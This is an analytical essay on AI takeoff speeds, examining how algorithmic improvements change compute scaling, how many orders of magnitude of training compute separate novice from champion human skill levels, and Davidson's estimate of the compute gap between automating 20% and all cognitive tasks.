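In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI could automate cognitive work argues that better algorithms act on compute as an exponent, not as a multiplier. The reviewer's main evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), in which Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of recorded speech. Along the compute frontier, reducible loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. Both designs approached the same irreducible loss, so equal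 reducible losses mean equal performance.

Cutting the reducible loss by a factor of r takes log10(r) / exponent OOMs of compute. The exponent is 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so transformers need about 15% fewer OOMs for any r. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer.

The LSTM and transformer frontiers cross at about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and LSTMs do better below that point. If LSTMs reached novice level with 10^17 FLOP and champion level with 10^21, transformers would need 1.7 times as much compute for novice level but less than half as much for champion level. The width would therefore fall from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.4.

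The reviewer extends this to much larger budgets. The gain from switching to transformers grows as the transformers' compute to the power of 0.18, so it would grow about 150-fold between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. A forecaster who measured the gain at the lower budget and assumed it was constant would underestimate it at the higher budget by that factor. However, this is a very long extrapolation from one design change in speech models.

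*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for text and found a larger difference. The last three columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| Data | LSTM exponent | Transformer exponent | OOMs to halve reducible loss, LSTM | OOMs to halve it, transformer | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.167 | 0.197 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 15% |
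| Text | 0.067 | 0.093 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 28% |

They also measured the gain directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. If those losses marked novice and champion level, the width would be log10(3.4 / 2.5) / 0.067 ≈ 2.0 OOMs for LSTMs. Subtracting log10(29 / 7.9) ≈ 0.56, as in the formula above, gives 1.4 OOMs for transformers, which matches the width calculated from the transformer exponent.

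Most other improvements hardly changed the slope. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from the transformer, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, a 4% difference in width. Gains from separate improvements also overlapped. The individual gains over the LSTM multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together achieved 7.9-fold.

These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. Extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total gain since LSTMs is about 3,360-fold, compared with perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues show that changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the larger figure to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. The width is much less sensitive. If the transformer exponent is right and all of that error is in the LSTM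 exponent, the width shrinks by 21% to 35%.

### A gain that first shrinks and then grows

Dividing compute better between model size and data can also change the width. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice, which favoured larger models, to Hoffmann and colleagues' later advice to increase size and data about equally. It gives these values:

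| Budget under the earlier advice (FLOP) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

The two recommendations are nearly the same between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and diverge on either side. Switching from the earlier one to the later one can narrow the human range in one skill and widen it in another. If a skill took 10^20 FLOP at novice level and 10^24 at champion level under the earlier recommendation, the range narrows from 4 OOMs to 2.8. If it took 10^16 and 10^18, the range widens from 2 OOMs to 2.4.

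Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, may be another case. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. Forethought points to two papers, one that puts the gain at 7-fold for 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold for 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute, which would narrow the range further.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

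To measure how fast algorithms improve, researchers need a measure of performance that lasts for years, and most benchmarks don't. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by joining many tests into one scale. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

where s is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

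Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that shares a test with each of them. Suppose test 1 has difficulty 0, both tests have a slope of 1, and model A scores 73% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. A's capability is ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1, so test 2 must have difficulty 2. Model B, which took only test 2 and scored 50%, therefore has capability 2, one unit more than A.

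The real fit adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A single number misses some of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

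The next step separates compute from algorithms with

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k comes from families of models that share a training method, and b measures the quality of that method. The average k across three Llama families was 0.168, or 0.39 capability units per OOM of compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

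The uncertainty is very large because k differs so much between families. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a 4-fold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a 20-fold gain. Including statistical error, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. The method also assumes that progress changes only b. If better algorithms also raise k, the yearly gain depends on the scale at which it is measured, and Epoch AI had too little data to test this.

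### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The best-known estimate is lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and to an estimate of about 3-fold based on the prices of open models. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it.

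Other estimates are higher, mostly because they measure something else. One informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 measured catch-up progress. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median line implied a 16-fold gain per year and a weighted average implied 60-fold, but individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

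| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training improvements they could account for, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 0.5 |
| Rosetta Stone method | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× (1–50×) | 0.8 (0–1.7) |
| Catch-up analysis | Cheapest models to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 1.2–1.8 |

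Catching up is easier than leading because later developers can train on the output of models that already have the skill. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the original training compute, according to Epoch AI. Recent models also reason for longer before they answer, and the catch-up analysis counts the resulting gain as training efficiency. A critic of the analysis added that developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the benchmarks.

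Data quality matters for the leaders too. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and datasets from 2019 with later ones. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, better data engineering produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Nobody has established whether better data mostly shifts the curve or changes its slope.

Some of the measured progress may really be growth in compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the historical path of growing budgets, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The lower estimates also have problems. Ho and colleagues' model treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argues that correcting this could make the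 estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's essay nonetheless gives a guess of about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

### Adding the gains back

Because methods improve between models, a line through the record-setters of successive years makes the range look too narrow in raw FLOP. The missing part is the algorithmic gain over the years between the two ends:

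W = W_raw + g × T

Here g is the gain in OOMs per year and T is the number of years the record took to cross the range.

On the Rosetta Stone scale, correcting for better algorithms can more than double the width of a one-unit range, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The record rose by 0.55 units a year, so crossing that range took 1.8 years. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the raw width is 1.1 OOMs. Adding 0.77 OOMs a year for algorithms brings it to 2.5. The slope within the Llama families gives 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6 OOMs directly. The two results are not independent, because both depend on the same k.

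Fitting one line to all models with known training compute, old and new, gives a k of 0.22 instead of 0.168. One unit then appears to be 2.0 orders of magnitude wide, because the small recent models in the data again reduce the distortion.

The corrected width is only as accurate as the estimate of g. If g were 3-fold a year, the same range would be 2.0 OOMs wide, and if it were 60-fold, 4.3 OOMs. The catch-up figures don't apply here, because a record-setting model has no stronger model to learn from.

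When the slope has changed, the width also depends on which method is held fixed. Suppose the novice-level model is an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP and the champion-level model is a transformer trained with 10^20, a raw difference of 4 OOMs. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, an LSTM would need 10^22.7 FLOP to match the champion, while a transformer would need only 10^15.1 to match the novice. The range is therefore 6.7 OOMs wide for LSTMs, which is also its width in effective compute relative to the LSTM. A developer who trains transformers would need to increase compute by only 4.9 OOMs to go from novice to champion level.

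For the same reason, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress has little meaning without its reference method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which they assume a constant twofold gain. Researchers can avoid the correction by training small models with the current method until one matches the novice, which takes little compute because novice level is at the low end of the compute range.

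## Whether the width is similar across skills

If all skills had about the same width, a forecaster could measure it in Go or on a science test and apply it to skills that nobody has tested. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) relies partly on this kind of extrapolation. It forecasts how much AI will speed up AI research, which requires an estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments. AI Futures Project based that estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics.

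The estimate matters a lot. In the group's previous model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improves. Most of the difference comes from slower growth in taste.

### What equal widths would mean

Two skills have equal widths if the same growth in training compute takes AI between the same two human levels in both, such as from the median practitioner to the best in a thousand. Width depends on the gap between those levels as well as the slope, so skills with equal slopes can have different widths. If two games both have a slope of 500 Elo points per OOM, but novice and champion are 1,000 points apart in one and 2,000 in the other, the widths are 2 and 4 OOMs. Skills with unequal slopes can also have similar widths, as GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 do.

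Standard deviations (SDs) of human skill offer a way to match levels across skills. If AI gains s SDs per OOM, then

W = (z_champion − z_novice) / s

where z is the number of SDs above the median. Skills with the same s have the same width between any two matched levels.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that s is about 1.2 for professional skill, measured in effective compute. The same OOM also lets a developer run three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast, so putting the whole gain into skill would presumably yield more than 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt says 1.2 sounds too precise, and that he means a bit above 1 SD "with huge error bars".

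His first line of evidence compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams taken by people. He converted each model's percentile into SDs and subtracted:

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (SDs) |
|---|---|
| AP calculus | 1.9 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| SAT reading and maths | 0.5 |

GPT-4 scored an average of 1.2 SDs higher than GPT-3.5 on the exams. Greenblatt estimates that the two models are 1 to 1.5 OOMs apart in effective compute. GPT-3.5 used roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and was probably too small for the length of its training, which widens the gap in effective compute a little. The gain is therefore 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. GPT-4 was already close to the top of the GRE verbal scale, so the measured gain on that exam may understate its improvement.

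OpenAI's reasoning models provide a second line of evidence. Greenblatt finds that o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about 1 SD, both on Codeforces and in the AIME maths competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt considers a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 plausible. The Codeforces percentiles that OpenAI published (62nd, 89th and 99.8th) instead imply gains of 0.9 and 1.7 SDs. If both increases in compute were tenfold, the average is about 1.3 SDs per OOM, though o3 also gained from choosing among many solutions. These figures are for RL compute, not total training compute.

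AlphaGo Zero gives a much higher figure. Greenblatt estimates that it gained 1.9 SDs between hours 15 and 40 of training, with less than a threefold increase in compute, assuming Go has between 100,000 and 1 million serious players. That is over 4 SDs per OOM. He lowers this to between 2 and 4 because it comes from a single run, and to perhaps 1 without search. He also thinks the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, probably crossed the human range much more slowly.

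### Brain size and IQ

The highest estimate comes from people. A person whose brain is 1 SD larger than average has about 12% more brain volume and, on average, an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. The number of 12% steps in a tenfold increase is

1 / log10(1.12) ≈ 20

so an OOM of brain volume is about 20 SDs of brain size, and 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, s is 6.

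That proportionality is the weakest assumption. Larger brains may have more synapses per neuron, as a comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests, so compute may grow faster than volume. Volume may also correspond to model size, which developers increase together with the amount of data. The table shows how much this matters:

| How compute grows with brain volume | SDs of IQ per OOM of compute |
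|---|---|
| In proportion to volume | 6 |
| As volume to the power of 1.5 | 4 |
| As the square of volume, because of extra synapses | 3 |
| As the square of volume, because data grows with size | 3 |
| As the fourth power, if both apply | 1.5 |

Greenblatt gives 5 SDs for the second row. In that row, though, 12% more volume means 19% more compute, so a tenfold increase in compute contains about 13 such steps, which add up to 4 SDs rather than 5. He doesn't consider the last row, which would bring the brain estimate close to his figure for exams.

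Several other assumptions could be wrong. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same, so part of the correlation between brain size and IQ may not be caused by size. A tenfold larger brain uses ten times as much compute to think, whereas an AI model trained with ten times as much compute typically needs only about three times as much to run. Greenblatt lowers his estimate to 4 or 5 SDs for this reason. The estimate could also be too low, because people with larger brains don't get more data to learn from, while developers can increase both model size and data.

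The calculation also extrapolates a long way. Brain volume only doubles, an increase of 0.3 OOMs, between 3 SDs below average and 3 SDs above. Because the correlation between IQ and brain size is 0.3, two people 6 SDs apart in IQ differ on average by only 1.8 SDs in brain size, or about 23% in volume. Nearly all of the difference between them must have other causes, so we can infer little from brain size about how much compute separates a novice from an expert.

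Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight, but it raises his overall guess. He expects AI to move closer to the brain's curve as it becomes clearly superhuman. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* guesses about 3.3 SDs per OOM, which is in the middle of the brain estimates. It calls even the resulting range surprisingly wide.

### From standard deviations to widths

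In a field of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. Dividing 5 by s gives the width from median to best:

| Evidence | SDs per OOM | Width (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 0.8–1.2 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Reasoning models, RL compute only | About 1 | 5 |
| Greenblatt's central guess | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 2–4 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Brain size | 2–6 | 0.8–2.5 |

A developer would need about 7 times as much compute to go from median to best at 6 SDs per OOM, and nearly 2 million times as much at 0.8.

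Greenblatt also has a rank-based model, in which each OOM of effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. He proposes this only for the top quarter or so of a profession, but if it held from the median up, going from 1,000,000th to first would take log10(1,000,000) / log10(20) ≈ 4.6 OOMs. That is close to the 4.2 from the SD model. The two models differ more near the top, where going from 2,000th to first takes 2.5 OOMs in the rank model and 1.5 in the SD model.

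Greenblatt suspects that the rank model is more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has historically taken longer there than the SD model predicts. Above that level, the progress predicted by the rank model seems too slow. He thinks that the best Go program anyone could now build with 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the human champion, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. In the rank model, 3 OOMs only reach the best player from 8,000 Earths, and reaching the best from a billion would take 6.9 OOMs. In the SD model, 3 OOMs are enough to reach the best from a billion.

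The Codeforces results also support measuring progress in SDs, as he notes. The share of people ahead of the model fell from 38% for o1-preview to 11% for o1 and 0.2% for o3, so rank improved 3.5-fold in the first step and 55-fold in the second. In SDs, the second step was only 1.8 times as large as the first.

### The widths side by side

No study reports a measured width between two human levels, so every figure in this table is calculated or guessed. The last column gives the weakest input to each figure. Chess is missing because its estimates use slopes from other games.

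| Skill | Endpoints | Width (OOMs) | Compute | Models | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board | Random to perfect play | 3.6 | Training | Family | No human ratings |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Beginner to champion | 1.1 | Training | Single run | Beginner placed by style of play |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Thousandth best to best | 0.35 | Training | Single run | Ratings read off a graph |
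| Go, KataGo | Thousandth best to best | 2.3 | Training | Single run, growing network | Human gap from another rating scale |
| GPQA | Skilled outsiders to specialists | 2.6 | Training | Many families | Slope from mixed models |
| MMLU | Crowdworkers to experts | 4.4–5.3 | Training | Mostly one family | Expert score is an estimate |
| GRE verbal | 10th to 91st percentile | 2.3 | Training | One family | Two practice tests |
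| GRE quantitative | 10th to 91st percentile | 4.5 | Training | One family | Two practice tests |
| Programming contests | 11th to 99.8th percentile | 1.8–4.4 | RL only | Successive models | Growth in compute is assumed |
| Length of tasks | One minute to eight hours | 3.9–7.0 | Training | Many families | Endpoints aren't skill levels |
| Professional skill | Median to best of 2 million | 4.2 | Effective | None | Greenblatt's guess |
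| IQ, from brain size | Median to best of 2 million | 0.8–2.5 | Brain volume as a substitute | People | Link between volume and compute |

The two GRE rows are the best test of similarity. They use the same models, test-takers and percentiles, so errors in the compute estimates affect both equally. The quantitative range is about twice as wide as the verbal one. Greenblatt's exam figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also consistent with a wider quantitative range, since the verbal gain was 1.4 times the quantitative gain.

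The percentiles are 2.6 SDs apart. Dividing that by the two widths gives 1.1 SDs per OOM for verbal skill and 0.6 for quantitative skill. Over the 5 SDs from median to best, those rates would give widths of 4.4 and 8.6 OOMs. A forecaster who used the verbal width for quantitative skill would underestimate the compute needed by a factor of more than 10,000.

Two other rows can be converted into SDs. In Go, the step from thousandth best to best is 1.7 to 1.9 SDs, so KataGo gained 0.7 to 0.8 SDs per OOM. That falls between the two GRE figures. The programming row gives 0.9 to 2.3 SDs, but that is per OOM of RL compute, so it can't be compared with the others. GPQA and MMLU have no known distribution of human scores, and their lower endpoints differ.

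Random errors in the training compute estimates also make the GPQA width look too large, because they flatten the fitted slope. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* lists GLM-4's training compute as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take an OOM, because the model's size is speculative. If the models' true compute had an SD of 1 OOM and the errors had an SD of half an OOM, the fitted slope would be 20% too low, and the real width would be 2.1 OOMs instead of 2.6.

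Growth rates are a less direct test but cover more fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares the length of the tasks AI can complete in different domains. In visual computer use, where a model operates a screen as a person would, these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but their length was growing at a similar rate. If task length grows as compute to the power of 0.694, as an informal fit to METR's data suggests, visual computer use lags by 2.3 to 2.9 OOMs of compute. A constant lag shifts both ends of the range by the same amount, so the width stays the same.

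Self-driving improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. But METR measured progress per year, so a field could look slow only because its developers increased compute slowly. METR also extrapolated many of the task lengths beyond the tasks in the benchmarks.

### Why the widths differ

Jones's Hex experiments show that the depth of a game can change the width while the slope stays the same. A slope of 510 Elo points per OOM fits every board, but the width grows from 0.5 OOMs on the 3×3 board to 3.6 on the 9×9 board. The pattern held when Jones calculated the ratings from games against a single top-rated opponent, which gave a slope of 600 points per OOM and widths of 0.3 and 3.6 OOMs.

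A deeper game leaves more room for people to differ, but they may not use all of it, so the human range may not widen in the same way. If novices and champions were always 240 points apart, the human range would be about 0.5 OOMs wide on every board. If they always covered the middle 60% of the scale, it would grow from 0.3 to 2.2 OOMs.

Depth is a poor explanation for differences in slope. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, Connect Four and Pentago both had an exponent of 0.55, even though Connect Four games lasted 25 moves on average and Pentago games 17, and Pentago offers far more choices per turn. The exponent for network size was also nearly the same in both games, and Neumann and Gros suggest that it may be typical of some class of games that nobody has yet identified. They also calculate an exponent of roughly 0.5 from another group's results for simulated humanoids playing football,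 but that exponent is for training data instead of compute, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The quality of feedback probably matters more for recent models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA and two sets of maths problems.

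If a gain of this size applies only at champion level, two skills whose ranges were equally wide before 2024 could now differ in width by an order of magnitude of pre-training compute when developers can check answers automatically in only one of them. But automatic checking can't explain the GRE result, because the quantitative range is wider than the verbal one even though maths answers are easier to check. The Llama models behind those figures also came out before o1.

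How much people train could explain part of the GRE difference. Some applicants have engineering degrees and others stopped studying maths at school, but nearly all of them read a great deal. This would spread people out more in maths, so each human SD would cover a larger improvement.

Practice and selection also affect comparisons between exams. Students who take AP calculus have all studied the subject, so their scores may vary less than those of the broader group who take the SAT. If their scores varied half as much, the same improvement would count as twice as many SDs. GPT-4's gain in AP calculus was nearly four times its gain on the SAT, and some of that difference may come from who takes each exam. Greenblatt acknowledges a related problem in his estimate, which applies SDs from the general population to people within a profession. None of these studies measured how long people had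 practised, so this explanation is untested.

The largest known difference in width comes from the method of measurement. The width from the thousandth-best to the best human player differs more than sixfold between AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, although the game and the human levels are the same. The widths for the two GRE skills differ only by a factor of two. AlphaGo Zero's narrow range is therefore poor evidence that Go is easier to master than other skills, since most of the difference could disappear if researchers compared finished networks of different sizes.

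## From one skill to most cognitive work

Even if every skill took the same increase in training compute to go from novice to champion, that increase would not be the gap between AI that can do some jobs and AI that can do all of them, because AI may reach novice level in one skill long before it does in another. Developers have to cover that difference too.

The best-known estimate of the larger distance comes from Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could automate the economy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines the effective FLOP gap as the ratio

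C_100 / C_20

where C_100 is the effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, and C_20 is the same for 20% of them. His best guess is a ratio of 10,000, or 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. He counts effective compute in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the method stays fixed, as it does in the compute width.

Cognitive tasks include everything that people could do remotely and everything that their brains do on site. For a plumber, that covers working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next, but not the physical work. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means the tasks that accounted for 20% of the pay. AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take an organisation less than a year.

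Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driving could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. His economic model needs an amount of compute for every share of tasks, and its code spaces these amounts by a fixed rule. With his best guesses, the rule gives:

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Effective compute (FLOP) | OOMs below full automation |
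|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 0 |

The spacing is an assumption. Starting at 5% would widen the gap to 5.4 orders of magnitude, and starting at 50% would narrow it to 2.3.

### From one range to the gap

Davidson's evidence includes the compute that AI needs to cross the human range within one domain. Treating such a range as an estimate of the gap requires four premises:

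1. The bottom of the range is the level at which people start to get paid for the work.
2. The top of the range is the level that the most demanding paid work requires.
3. Other tasks have ranges of about the same width.
4. Those ranges start at about the same amount of compute.

When tasks start at different points, the range of compute across them can be much wider than the range for any one task. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI reaches novice level at checking invoices with 10^24 FLOP and champion level with 10^27, but needs 10^29 FLOP to reach novice level at negotiating contracts and 10^32 to reach champion level. Each range is 3 OOMs wide, but the novice points are 5 OOMs apart, so going from novice at invoices to champion at contracts takes 8 OOMs. A forecaster who had studied only one of the tasks would underestimate the increase in compute needed to span both by a factor of 100,000.

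The distance also depends on how much skill each job requires:

| Skill needed for invoices | Skill needed for contracts | OOMs between the two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Champion | 8 |
| Novice | Novice | 5 |
| Champion | Champion | 5 |
| Champion | Novice | 2 |

If both jobs require the same level of skill, the distance is 5 OOMs however wide the ranges are.

The benchmark curves give a rough example. On the sigmoid fitted to the Llama models, the range from crowdworkers to experts on MMLU starts at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP and spans 5.3 OOMs. The range from skilled outsiders to specialists on GPQA spans 2.6 OOMs and ends at about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Together they cover 6.1 OOMs, although the bottom of the MMLU curve is doubtful and neither test measures how well a model would do a job.

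### Davidson's evidence

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives each line of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Estimate of the gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains | More than 3, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2–3, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
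| Short and long training tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The comparison between domains starts from Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT models' benchmark scores. When the scores are extrapolated with straight lines, the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 OOMs before the last. With sigmoids, the gap is about 5 OOMs. Davidson lowers the 5 to 4 by leaving out a text-completion test that closely resembles the models' training, and then to 3 because later models divide compute better between size and data. He then adds 2 OOMs, for a total of 5, because researchers choose benchmarks that are suitably hard for current models, while paid tasks vary much more.

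The type of training could widen the gap further. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters, and OpenAI's language model GPT-1 had 117 million. Yet AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10^19, a difference of 4.3 OOMs. If some jobs need reinforcement learning like AlphaStar's while others need only a language model of similar size, the gap could be as large as 8 OOMs.

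Davidson compares GPT-2 with GPT-3, which used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them, which is 5 OOMs, or 4 with better use of compute. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* applies similar reasoning to GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are about 2 OOMs apart. The improvement between them seems smaller than going from 20% of human jobs to all of them, so automating the remaining jobs would probably take more than 2 OOMs.

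In Go, Davidson puts an intermediate amateur about 2,800 Elo points below the best player. From AlphaGo Zero's graphs, he estimates that each doubling of training compute adds 300 to 700 points, so crossing the range takes 4 to 9 doublings, or about 1 to 3 OOMs. Those graphs show single training runs, which can make a range look too narrow. At KataGo's slope of 560 points per OOM, crossing it would take 5 OOMs.

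The brain comparisons give smaller figures. Human brains have roughly three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of 3 for better "software". Together these make a roughly tenfold difference in brain power, which corresponds to 1 OOM of training compute if he counts the computation in a lifetime of learning, or 2 if training data grows with model size. The gap is therefore 1 to 2 OOMs if the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross it. Starting from rats gives 4 to 6, but he finds it less plausible that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks, even if people had bred them for it. A calculation from brain size and IQ, similar to Greenblatt's, gives about 1 OOM, which Davidson raises to 2 or 3 because AI is much better at some tasks than at others.

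The training-task estimate is based on how long a model has to work before developers can tell whether a change has improved it. Increasing that time from 10 seconds to a month multiplies it by about 10^5. Davidson gives this estimate little weight because he isn't sure the concept is useful.

The last row has the opposite effect. Davidson imagines 100 small tasks, with each larger job made up of 90 of them. Suppose employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the 90, and AI learns the small tasks in random order. AI would then have to learn roughly 89 of the 100 before it could take over any part of a typical job, and most jobs would go from no automation to full automation as it learned the last 11.

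Davidson arrived at 4 OOMs partly by taking a weighted average of an adjusted version of these figures. The published weights and the midpoints of his best guesses, with 5 for the training-task row, give nearly the same result:

(4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5 + 2 × 5) / 14 ≈ 4.2

The total compute needed for full automation also limits the gap. Davidson's median estimate of that total is 10^36 FLOP, and the largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24, so the gap can't exceed 11.5 OOMs. (His summary gives 7.5, which seems to be a mistake.) He also thought 10^27 FLOP would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs. His best guess for the gap was 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation takes only 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it takes 10^38 or more.

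### A landscape of tasks

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer who argued that better algorithms change the slope also doubts that ranges within one domain are relevant. These ranges can overstate the gap because they include levels of skill that nobody pays for. In Go, for example, only the very best players make a living. The ranges can also understate the gap because they leave out differences between tasks in how hard they are for machines relative to people. AI had passed the best humans in some domains before it reached the bottom of the human range in others.

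The reviewer suggests thinking of intellectual work as a landscape in which each piece of land is a task. Its area is the size of the market for that task, and its height, in OOMs, is how difficult the task is for AI compared with people who can compete at it. As AI improves, a tide rises over the land, an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The gap is the difference in height between the highest and lowest points. Davidson's version starts slightly higher, when the water already covers 20% of the land. In the invented example, contracts lie 5 OOMs above invoices if both jobs require the same level of skill.

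For the same reason, the reviewer treats the brain evidence as a lower bound. More demanding work tends to require a higher IQ, though even people with an IQ of about 85 can earn money at some tasks. Tasks that require the same IQ can also differ greatly in how hard they are for machines. AI has to overcome both kinds of difficulty, and the brain evidence covers only the first. A primate with a growing brain would probably overtake people at almost everything at about the same time, because chimpanzees and people have similar brains. AI is built differently and will probably become useful in many fields well before it surpasses people in all of them. The reviewer concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, since AI could be so good at some tasks that its weaknesses elsewhere stop mattering.

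### Averages and lower bounds

The reviewer thinks Davidson should have used roughly the largest lower bound instead of an average. If one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5, and the average of 3.5 is too low.

This criticism affects the estimate more than the doubts about within-domain evidence do. Removing that evidence lowers the weighted average only from 4.2 to 4.0 OOMs. Treating Davidson's best guesses as lower bounds would put the gap at 5 OOMs or more, before any reduction for the difficulty of automating part of a job.

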